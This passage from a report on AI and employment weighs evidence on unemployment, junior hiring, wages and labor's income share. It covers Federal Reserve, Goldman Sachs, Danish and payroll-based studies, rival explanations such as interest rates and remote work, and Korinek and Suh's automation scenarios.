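Anthropic's null result is therefore compatible with both estimates. Ahn and Carollo, of the Federal Reserve Board, used the same household survey but grouped workers differently, combining the 2023 exposure ratings with a measure of adoption based on how often job postings ask for AI skills. Workers in jobs that rank high on both still have lower unemployment than others, but their rate has risen more since language models arrived because unemployed people from these jobs now take longer to find work. Their risk of losing a job has changed about as much as other workers'. Ahn and Carollo stress that their figure of 0.2 points is very uncertain, and they see recent signs of recovery in hiring.

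### Job losses that barely raise unemployment

Because people count as unemployed only while they look for work, slow displacement adds few of them at any one time:

extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × average search in years

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Suppose this takes ten years and each displaced worker finds a new job after three months. Then 0.9 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI each year, which raises the unemployment rate by only 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.2 percentage points. If employers instead dismissed all of them within one year and the average search took six months, unemployment would be 4.5 percentage points higher that year. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, so the next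 recession may look more like the second case. A null result from a period without a recession can't rule that out.

Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison would also miss any effect that AI has on exposed and unexposed workers alike. If programmers who lose their jobs stop eating out, restaurants need fewer cooks, and unemployment rises in parallel in both groups.

The survey's unemployment rates by occupation leave out new graduates, so Massenkoff and McCrory also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who start a new job each month. That share has stayed at about 2 percent in unexposed occupations, but in the most exposed occupations it has been 14 percent lower on average since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. There was no such drop among workers over 25.

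This 14 percent drop is the study's only sign of harm, and it is barely statistically significant. That implies a standard error of about 7 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 percent. Estimates that barely reach significance also tend to be too high. If the true drop were 7 percent, for example, an estimate would have to be about 14 percent or more, at least double the true figure, to count as significant. Massenkoff and McCrory add that surveys often record job changes inaccurately, and that the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. But the drop matches payroll records for young workers, which makes it more credible than it would be alone.

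*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by their college major's exposure to AI. In the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. These declines are compatible with the null result of Fairlie and Wu, who studied graduates of all majors together. If a fifth of graduates come from the most exposed majors, a 5-point drop in their employment lowers employment among all graduates by only 1 point.

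### Danish firms that encourage chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compare workers and workplaces that have adopted AI chatbots with similar ones that have not, rather than comparing exposed jobs with unexposed ones. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the economists linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

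Workers who used chatbots already earned more than those who didn't before ChatGPT existed, and the difference did not grow afterward. Users earned about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent more if not. By December 2024, chatbots' average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The first version of the study ruled out effects larger than 1 percent, according to FlowingData (2025). Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also changed by less than 2 percent relative to other workplaces.

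Humlum and Vestergaard could detect at least one effect of a few percent. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently switched occupations.

The study also tests whether AI explains the decline in jobs for young people. Early-career workers' share of employment in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, from a base of about 8 percent. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the share fell by at most a third of a point more than elsewhere. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged them, so adoption can account for at most:

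0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

That is less than a quarter of the decline. It is probably the best evidence so far that something other than AI use held back young workers in Denmark through 2024. Denmark is a good place to study this because employers there can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American employers can.

But the test would miss a firm that stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to do their work later, if the firm had not yet encouraged anyone to use it. Such firms would be in the comparison group and would make AI's effect look smaller. Workers in the comparison group also use AI. Where employers took no initiative, 41 percent of workers had tried a chatbot at work, against 76 percent where employers encouraged it but offered neither training nor a company chatbot. If chatbots reduced the labor needed from each user by 5 percent, hours at encouraging workplaces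 would fall by only (0.76 − 0.41) × 5, or 1.75 percent, relative to the others. The study could not rule out a fall that small, because it can exclude only those larger than 2 percent.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters can't reveal an effect that reaches both, a problem Humlum and Vestergaard call the "missing intercept." They argue that any such effect is small, because the 11 occupations' share of the country's hours and earnings stayed at 20 percent and because 99.5 percent of non-users said that AI had not affected their pay. This argument is persuasive for earnings but weaker for hiring, because a survey of employees leaves out people nobody hired.

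Work did change inside these firms. Among chatbot users, 85 percent spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, and in workplaces with active initiatives about 17 percent had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. The two economists conclude that firms reorganize work before it affects pay or hours. Their conclusion fits the long lags after earlier technologies, but the data would also fit a technology that never has much effect on either.

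### The mix of occupations

If AI eliminated many jobs in some occupations and few in others, the mix of occupations would shift. A common measure of such a shift is the share of workers who would have to change occupations to restore the old mix:

change in mix = ½ × sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring signs

If exposed occupations shrink from 20 to 18 percent of employment and all others grow from 80 to 82, the change is ½ × (2 + 2), or 2 percent.

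The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has tracked the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release. Writing for Brookings about the first 33 months, its researchers reasoned that large-scale automation would have reduced employment in the jobs most at risk, but they found a broadly stable labor market. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* reports that the mix was changing but had begun to change before ChatGPT. By mid-2026 the pattern still resembled the one seen when computers and the internet arrived, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the lab's October 14, 2026 analysis again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

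These results are evidence against the claim that AI has already displaced a large share of office workers, but they are much weaker evidence about young workers. In the ADP payroll data, exposed occupations' share of young workers' jobs fell from about 57 to 52 percent. If young workers are 8 percent of the workforce, that changes the national mix of occupations by 0.4 percentage points, which ordinary shifts between occupations could easily hide. The resemblance to computers and the internet offers limited reassurance, because both technologies eventually changed the mix of occupations a great deal.

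### Unemployment and exposure in late 2026

In December 2025, Goldman Sachs economists still saw no economy-wide relationship between exposure to AI and labor market outcomes (Fortune, 2025). In late October 2026, however, a Goldman analysis showed unemployment rising with AI exposure across industries outside technology, including finance, telecommunications and administrative services. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the analysis and the Financial Times' reservations about it, including that the data cover only the United States.

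The pattern is harder to dismiss because it holds without technology companies, which had other reasons to cut jobs, such as having hired too many people during the pandemic. But a trend across the remaining sectors can still depend on one or two industries. High interest rates, for example, could hurt finance whether or not banks used AI.

Companies still attribute few layoffs to AI. Goldman strategist Sarah Dong counts 208,000 since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026 (Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Dong nevertheless describes AI's impact as "increasingly visible", mainly in fields such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Goldman also counts 319,000 new construction jobs from building data centers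 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). These more than offset the layoffs in the national total, though probably few of the people laid off moved into construction.

Goldman expects the "low-hire, low-fire" labor market to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). If layoffs increase, the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues may show it early. The tracker uses unemployment insurance claims, which cover far more people than a survey sample, so it can detect smaller effects. However, new graduates who have never worked generally can't file a claim.

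The newest national figures, published on December 4, 2026, show weak job growth and low unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, and 59.3 percent of adults had a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its figure for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000 (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026). That revision is more than three times the monthly effect that Goldman Sachs attributed to AI in April, so nobody could find an effect as small as Goldman's estimate in the monthly totals.

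Job growth has averaged 71,000 a month in 2026 and 47,000 over the last three months. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points out that with almost no net immigration, 47,000 is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The labor force shrank by 178,000 people in November. If all of them were unemployed people who stopped looking for work, that alone would have lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, as much as Goldman Sachs thinks AI has raised it.

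## Separating AI from other causes

The effect of AI on employment is the difference between the world as it is and a world without AI:

effect of AI = actual employment − employment if AI had not spread

Researchers can't observe what employment would be without AI, so they have to estimate it from jobs or firms that AI has affected less. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is over whether these are a fair comparison.

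### Difference-in-differences

Most studies of AI and employment use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. Suppose a small country has these numbers of young workers:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,000 | 930 |
| Other occupations | 1,000 | 1,040 |

Employment fell by 70 in exposed occupations and grew by 40 in the others. If exposed occupations would also have grown by 40 without AI, then AI reduced their employment by 110:

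(930 − 1,000) − (1,040 − 1,000) = −110

The method therefore assumes that employment in the two groups would have moved together without AI. If higher interest rates eliminated 80 jobs in the exposed occupations but only 10 in the others, they would account for 70 of the 110 missing jobs and AI for 40, but the table would be the same.

Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Young workers in more and less exposed occupations did not, because the pandemic affected them differently. Researchers can also compare more similar groups. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compares job postings for junior and senior software developers, since a slump in the software business should affect both. After ChatGPT's release, junior postings fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. A general hiring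 slowdown might hurt beginners in every field, so the paper makes the same comparison for other technical jobs. The drop was smaller in related occupations and absent in mechanical engineering.

### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). When borrowing costs more, firms put off expanding and hire fewer people. If higher rates caused the decline in young workers' jobs, the decline should have begun in spring 2022 and eased once rates stopped rising.

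Iscenko and Curto Millet, two Google economists writing for the Economic Innovation Group, argue for this explanation. Job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build the model behind ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and OpenAI did not sell a version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August.

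Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that a general slowdown might seem to affect only the young, because workers soon age out of a narrow youngest age group. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by 25 percent. Older groups would stay the same size, because younger colleagues would age into them.

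Exposed occupations may also be more sensitive to the economy. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. In early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause, job postings for exposed occupations also fell more than postings for other occupations.

Unemployment insurance records show similar timing. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. In a simple analysis, the release seemed to have a large effect, which vanished when they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations more than others. But there is only one national interest rate, and it rose and stayed high as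 AI began to spread, so almost anything that hurt exposed occupations in those years could look like an effect of interest rates.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell behind whether or not their occupations were sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affect a software company.

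The better argument from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is that interest rates stabilized and then fell, while the gap kept growing until at least mid-2026. However, they concede that when they adjust for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. The two sides therefore disagree less about 2022 and 2023 than about the years since. Interest rates explain the first drop in hiring well, but they don't easily explain why the gap was still widening three years after rates stopped rising.

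A weak labor market can also hurt entry-level workers without a further rise in interest rates. St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) argues that when firms hire and dismiss few workers, young people suffer first because they depend on new vacancies. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults than for other workers at every level of education, whereas AI should mainly affect graduates. However, another St. Louis Fed analysis, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the states of the bank's district to "AI job demand".

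### Pandemic hiring and the tax treatment of software research

Technology companies hired rapidly in 2020 and 2021, when much of daily life moved online, and some ended up with more staff than they needed. If the decline were a correction for this overhiring, it should be largest in technology and end once staffing returned to normal.

A correction in technology fits part of the decline. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied large companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Among those that didn't buy it during the study, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of staff between January 2022 and December 2024, and Copilot can't have caused that drop. But a correction in technology can't explain the whole pattern. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, the gap among young workers hardly changed, and leaving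 out technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

A change in tax law also made software developers more expensive. From 2022, American companies had to deduct the cost of domestic research, including developers' pay, over five years instead of immediately. A startup that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on developers would previously have had no taxable profit. After the change, it could deduct only a tenth of that cost in the first year, because the five years began at mid-year. It would owe $189,000 in federal tax, at the 21 percent rate, on a taxable profit of $900,000, despite having no money left.

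If this rule reduced hiring, the effect should be limited to companies that do research, and hiring should recover after 2025, when Congress restored the immediate deduction. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year before July 2026. That is consistent with a recovery due to the tax change, but lower interest rates could have had the same effect. Frank and colleagues treat the tax explanation as an untested hypothesis. The tax change can't explain why fewer young people work in customer service.

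### Remote work and outsourcing

Remote work can make beginners less attractive to employers because they are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly. If this explains the decline, it should be largest in jobs that people can do from home, whether or not AI can do them.

The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly the same ones that rank high for remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. In separate analyses, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply, often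 becoming indistinguishable from zero. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors than similar firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from payroll records. Even among jobs that can't easily be done from home, young workers in the ones more exposed to AI fell behind. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, for example, have fairly high AI exposure but can't easily work from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible, AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. They suspect the difference comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online résumés instead of payrolls.

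The table shows how much each adjustment changes the payroll estimate. Each figure is the amount by which young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of that in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Shortfall | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | ±7 |
| Interest rates | 18 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15 points | ±9 |
| Education | 9 points | ±11 |
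| All three | 8 points | ±11 |

With all three adjustments, the result is compatible with no shortfall at all and also with the original 18 points.

Remote work might also have encouraged employers to move jobs abroad. If so, hiring should have held up better in places such as India than at headquarters. Raymond and Dillon found no shift toward India among firms that adopted Copilot, and hiring there may even have slowed more. This is evidence against the idea that AI tools encourage offshoring, but it doesn't show how much offshoring there would have been without them.

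### Immigration and tariffs

Occupations differ in their reliance on immigrant workers and their exposure to tariffs. Brookings says these differences could be mistaken for an effect of AI, but does not estimate the effect of either. Immigration can increase competition for entry-level jobs. TD Economics finds that rapid population growth worsened youth unemployment in Canada by enlarging the labor force. In the United States, immigration has fallen, which could widen or narrow the gap in youth employment between occupations. Construction firms that lose immigrant workers may hire more young Americans, but the departure of young immigrants also reduces the number of young workers in payroll records.

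Tariffs raise costs mainly for manufacturers and importers, which employ many people in jobs less exposed to AI. Tariffs should therefore narrow the gap between more and less exposed jobs and hide some of AI's effect. The largest recent American tariffs also came in 2025, after the gap had opened.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Exposure scores only indicate where AI might matter, so some economists compare firms that use it with firms that don't. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms had done so.

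From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends in firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. From early 2023 it fell in adopting firms, mainly because they hired less, and after six quarters it was down about 9 percent relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, and again found a drop of about 9 percent. Junior employment at adopting firms had not been unusually sensitive to changes in interest rates.

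Firms don't adopt AI at random. Suppose a successful firm that would have grown by 8 percent adopts AI and grows by only 5 percent as a result, while a struggling firm without AI grows by 2 percent. Comparing the two firms would make it seem that AI added 3 points to growth, when it removed 3. Comparisons of this kind have given opposite results. SIEPR cites a study in which employment rose by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI. Gallup found that, at organizations with at least 10,000 employees, 33 percent of workers reported staff reductions if their organization used AI, compared with 23 percent if it did not.

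*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reduces this problem by studying foreign affiliates of companies that adopt AI. An affiliate in Poland may get AI because its parent company in Chicago chose it, regardless of business conditions in Poland. The paper uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and finds that the junior share of affiliates' workforces fell relative to comparable affiliates, mainly because senior jobs grew. If an office has 30 juniors and 70 seniors and hires 10 more seniors, the junior share falls from 30 to 27 percent although no junior has lost a job. Lambert and Schindler's result also concerns the junior share of hires, so it may partly reflect more senior hiring.

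Raymond and Dillon found a source of variation that is closer to chance. Large firms rarely buy software outside scheduled contract reviews, and the 5,414 firms in the study had set their review dates with GitHub before Copilot existed. Firms with early reviews were more likely to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. If reviews persuade a quarter of firms to adopt and average hiring falls by 5 percent, the firms they persuaded must have cut hiring by 20 percent:

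effect of adopting = effect of the review on hiring ÷ effect of the review on adoption

Firms made about 55 technical hires a quarter before Copilot. A year after a review, the average had fallen to about 51, which implies that firms that adopted Copilot because of the review made about 39, a drop of 29 percent. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff did not change either, as one would expect if the cause was Copilot rather than a wider budget cut.

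This study is probably the most convincing evidence so far that AI itself has reduced some hiring. It also supports much of Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument, because Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to other shocks. But it covers only one coding tool at large firms until mid-2025, and Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Young programmers these firms turned away may have found jobs at smaller ones.

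Later changes in AI provide a test that the events of 2022 can't distort. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely American companies' share prices followed growth in the use of AI agents, and treated a stronger link as greater exposure. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, in September 2025, growth in job postings over six months was 4.7 percent lower at companies one standard deviation more exposed. There had been no such difference before, and senior postings showed no significant drop afterward. But share prices can follow AI use for many reasons, and in a broader analysis the effect was largest in health care, where AI agents would not obviously replace the most work.

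### Hiring less in anticipation of AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger were surprised that junior employment fell so soon after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Suppose training a new accountant costs a firm $50,000 in the first year, after which the firm gains $20,000 a year. If the firm expects software to take over the job in two years, it expects to recover only $20,000 of the training cost, so hiring the accountant doesn't pay, even if current software can't do any of the work.

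Anticipation makes the timing of a decline harder to interpret. A drop in hiring before a firm adopts AI normally counts as evidence against AI as the cause, but the firm might have cut hiring because of what it expected from AI. Anticipation could also be used to explain away almost any mismatch in dates. It is a plausible explanation for a decline in 2023, when executives often talked about AI, but not for the fall in postings in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

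The direct evidence on whether expectations about AI reduce hiring is mixed. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's staff, but only 14 percent reported a reduction a year later. Even so, 39 percent expected one in the following year. If firms are hiring less because of such forecasts, some of the lost jobs may return when the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

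### Layoffs blamed on AI and workers' own reports

Company announcements state a cause for layoffs, but they may not solve the problem of comparison, because executives may blame AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway, a practice called "AI washing". Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

SIEPR adds that some companies cut staff to free up money for investment in AI. Those layoffs are an effect of AI by the definition at the start of this section, since they would not have happened without it, but they are not evidence that AI can do the work. Most firms also seem to have adjusted by leaving vacancies unfilled, which layoff announcements don't capture. Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI could therefore be higher or lower than the number of jobs lost to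 AI.

Workers can report what happened to them, but they often don't know why. Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 percent had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent had received a promotion they connected with AI.

Dixon considers 3 percent surprisingly low, but it would amount to about 5 million people, about 25 times Goldman's count. Companies may not have announced most of these layoffs, or workers may have wrongly blamed AI. In a sample of this size, 3 percent is only about 38 people, so a few careless answers would make a large difference.

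The survey also left out people who were still unemployed. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports a 2025 survey of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the previous year. Of these, 13 percent thought AI had played a part and 73 percent said it had not. If 13 percent of the roughly 7 million unemployed Americans had lost a job to AI, Dixon's figure would rise by fewer than a million people.

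A larger omission is people who were never hired. A graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether the employer chose another candidate, ran out of money or gave the work to AI. Existing employees may be better able to tell. In a July 2026 survey by Epoch AI, one in five American workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

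## Wages and labor's share of income

AI can raise or lower wages, so they are hard to use as a sign of transformative AI. Suppose an AI assistant lets a translator finish 12 pages a day instead of 8. Each hour of the translator's work brings in more money as long as the price per page falls by less than a third, so pay can rise. But if software can translate a page alone for a few cents, clients have little reason to hire the translator, and pay falls.

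Automation may also raise wages for years and then lower them as it nears completion, so wages could be rising whether transformative AI is near or far off.

### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks that differ in complexity, which they measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task. Machines can do only those below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. Wages then go through four stages:

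1. Machines can do few tasks. Workers are scarce, so they earn more than a machine does.
2. Machines take over more tasks, and the workers who did them move to tasks that only people can do. The economy produces more of everything, which raises wages. Korinek and Suh call this the productivity effect.
3. Workers crowd into the few tasks that remain, so an extra worker adds less and less. This displacement effect eventually outweighs the productivity effect, and wages fall.
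4. The remaining tasks can no longer occupy everyone. Some workers have to compete with machines, and all workers earn only what a machine earns.

The last stage begins when the automated share of tasks reaches:

machines ÷ (machines + workers)

Here one machine is the amount of capital that does as much work as one person. With nine machines per worker and the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their equations simplify to:

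output per worker = 1 ÷ (m² ÷ 9 + (1 − m)²)

wage = (output per worker × (1 − m))²

m is the share of tasks that are automated, and a worker without machines produces 1 unit of output. These formulas hold until m reaches 90 percent, after which output and wages stay constant.

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
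| 60% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Wages keep rising until machines do about 68 percent of tasks, so they are still rising when automation is well advanced. The drop that follows can be steeper than in the table. In an example with ten machines per worker and stronger complementarity, Korinek and Suh find that wages rise until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before that share reaches 91 percent.

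The table holds the number of machines fixed. In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them, and workers become scarcer again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18 percent if they take over 9 percent. Beyond that, faster automation slows wage growth, to 12 percent a year when machines take over 12 percent of the remaining tasks. If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages can fall even if full automation never comes.

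Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | They rise along with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
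| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the first few years, wages would look much the same under business as usual as in the baseline AGI scenario, although only in the AGI scenario would they later collapse.

The results depend on the model's assumptions. If a fixed resource such as land or minerals limits growth, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If people insist on human priests and judges, wages could keep rising after machines can do everything, provided there are enough such jobs. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" could earn more and more while most people's pay falls. In the basic model, workers also change tasks instantly and at no cost. A translator who has to retrain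 as a nurse would lose income long before the average wage peaked.

### Pay in exposed occupations

Base pay in the ADP payroll data has changed little, even where young workers' employment has fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may have raised the value of some workers' skills and lowered that of others, with little net effect so far. Or wages may be sticky, meaning employers are slow to change them and especially reluctant to cut them.

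Sticky wages could explain why employment has changed more than pay. Suppose AI reduces the value of a junior employee's work by 10 percent, and the employer freezes pay instead of cutting it. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, inflation takes about three and a half years to lower real pay by 10 percent. Until then, the employee costs more than the work is worth, so the employer has a reason to hire fewer juniors.

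Young recruits' real starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Employers should find starting pay easier to lower than current employees' pay, because a new recruit has no earlier salary at the firm to compare it with. Either starting pay is sticky too, or employers value the young people they still hire about as much as before.

Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, finds that pay has risen faster than average in exposed industries while employment has shrunk. The changes are since fall 2022:

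| | Employment | Average weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | +2.5% | +7.5% |
| Most exposed tenth of industries | −1% | +8.5% |
| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% |

Across 205 occupations, Davis found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth, but the relationship varied with the experience premium, the extra pay that experienced workers earn over beginners. The premium is below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and above 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with wage growth that was 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no premium and about 0.2 points higher in those with a premium near the top of the range.

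Davis concludes that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced workers, in line with the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. The pattern fits that explanation, but the effects are small. Wage growth across the 205 occupations averaged about 2.2 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend.

### How average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise

Average pay also depends on who is employed. Consider a firm with 10 juniors who earn $60,000 and 10 seniors who earn $120,000. Five juniors leave, and because of AI the firm doesn't replace them:

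| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors at $60,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Seniors at $120,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Total pay | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Average pay | $90,000 | $100,000 |

If a firm shrinks its staff by a quarter by employing fewer low-paid junior workers, its average pay can rise by 11 percent even though nobody gets a raise and the firm spends 17 percent less on pay. Even if the firm also cut everyone's pay by 2 percent, the average would rise by almost 9 percent. This composition effect is a particular problem for research on AI, because the main suspected effect of AI so far is a drop in junior hiring.

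A change in the mix of workers may explain part of the pay increase in computer systems design. If all the lost jobs had belonged to juniors who earned half the average, average pay would have risen by 2.6 percent. Pay in the industry grew about 9 percentage points more than the national average, so most of the difference would still need another explanation. Replacing some juniors with seniors would have raised the average further.

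Following people who stay in the same job can reduce the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among workers who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, for both older and younger workers. The differences were small compared with the gap in young workers' employment, but they suggest that overall averages may hide some downward pressure on pay.

*AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (Axios, 2026) reports that Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management found a much larger effect when they compared pay in 11 highly exposed occupations with pay in less exposed ones. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in the exposed group, with larger losses for low earners and no significant effect on employment. This is nearly the reverse of the ADP result. With only 11 exposed occupations, trouble in one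 or two could change the estimate substantially, and Davis found no such relationship across 205 occupations. The evidence that AI affects pay is therefore weaker than the evidence that it affects young people's hiring.

### The labor share

The labor share is total pay divided by total income. Total pay is pay per hour times hours worked, and total income is output per hour times the same hours, so the hours cancel out:

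labor share = pay per hour ÷ output per hour

If output is $60 an hour and pay is $36, the labor share is 60 percent. Suppose AI raises output to $75 an hour and pay to $40. Workers earn 11 percent more, but the labor share falls to 53 percent. It falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output per hour:

growth of labor share ≈ growth of real pay per hour − growth of output per hour

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay in American nonfarm businesses rose by 0.7 percent and output per hour by 2.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Subtracting the growth in output per hour from the growth in pay gives a fall in the labor share of about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage points. This is approximate because the bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what businesses produce.

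In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation drives the labor share toward zero. Workers and machines then earn the same for the same work, so:

labor share after full automation = workers ÷ (workers + machines)

Labor's share of income is 10 percent with nine machines per worker and 1 percent with 99. If the number of machines grew by 18 percent a year, the share would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent in less than 15 years. Wages would stay flat during that time, while the income of people who owned machines would grow more than tenfold.

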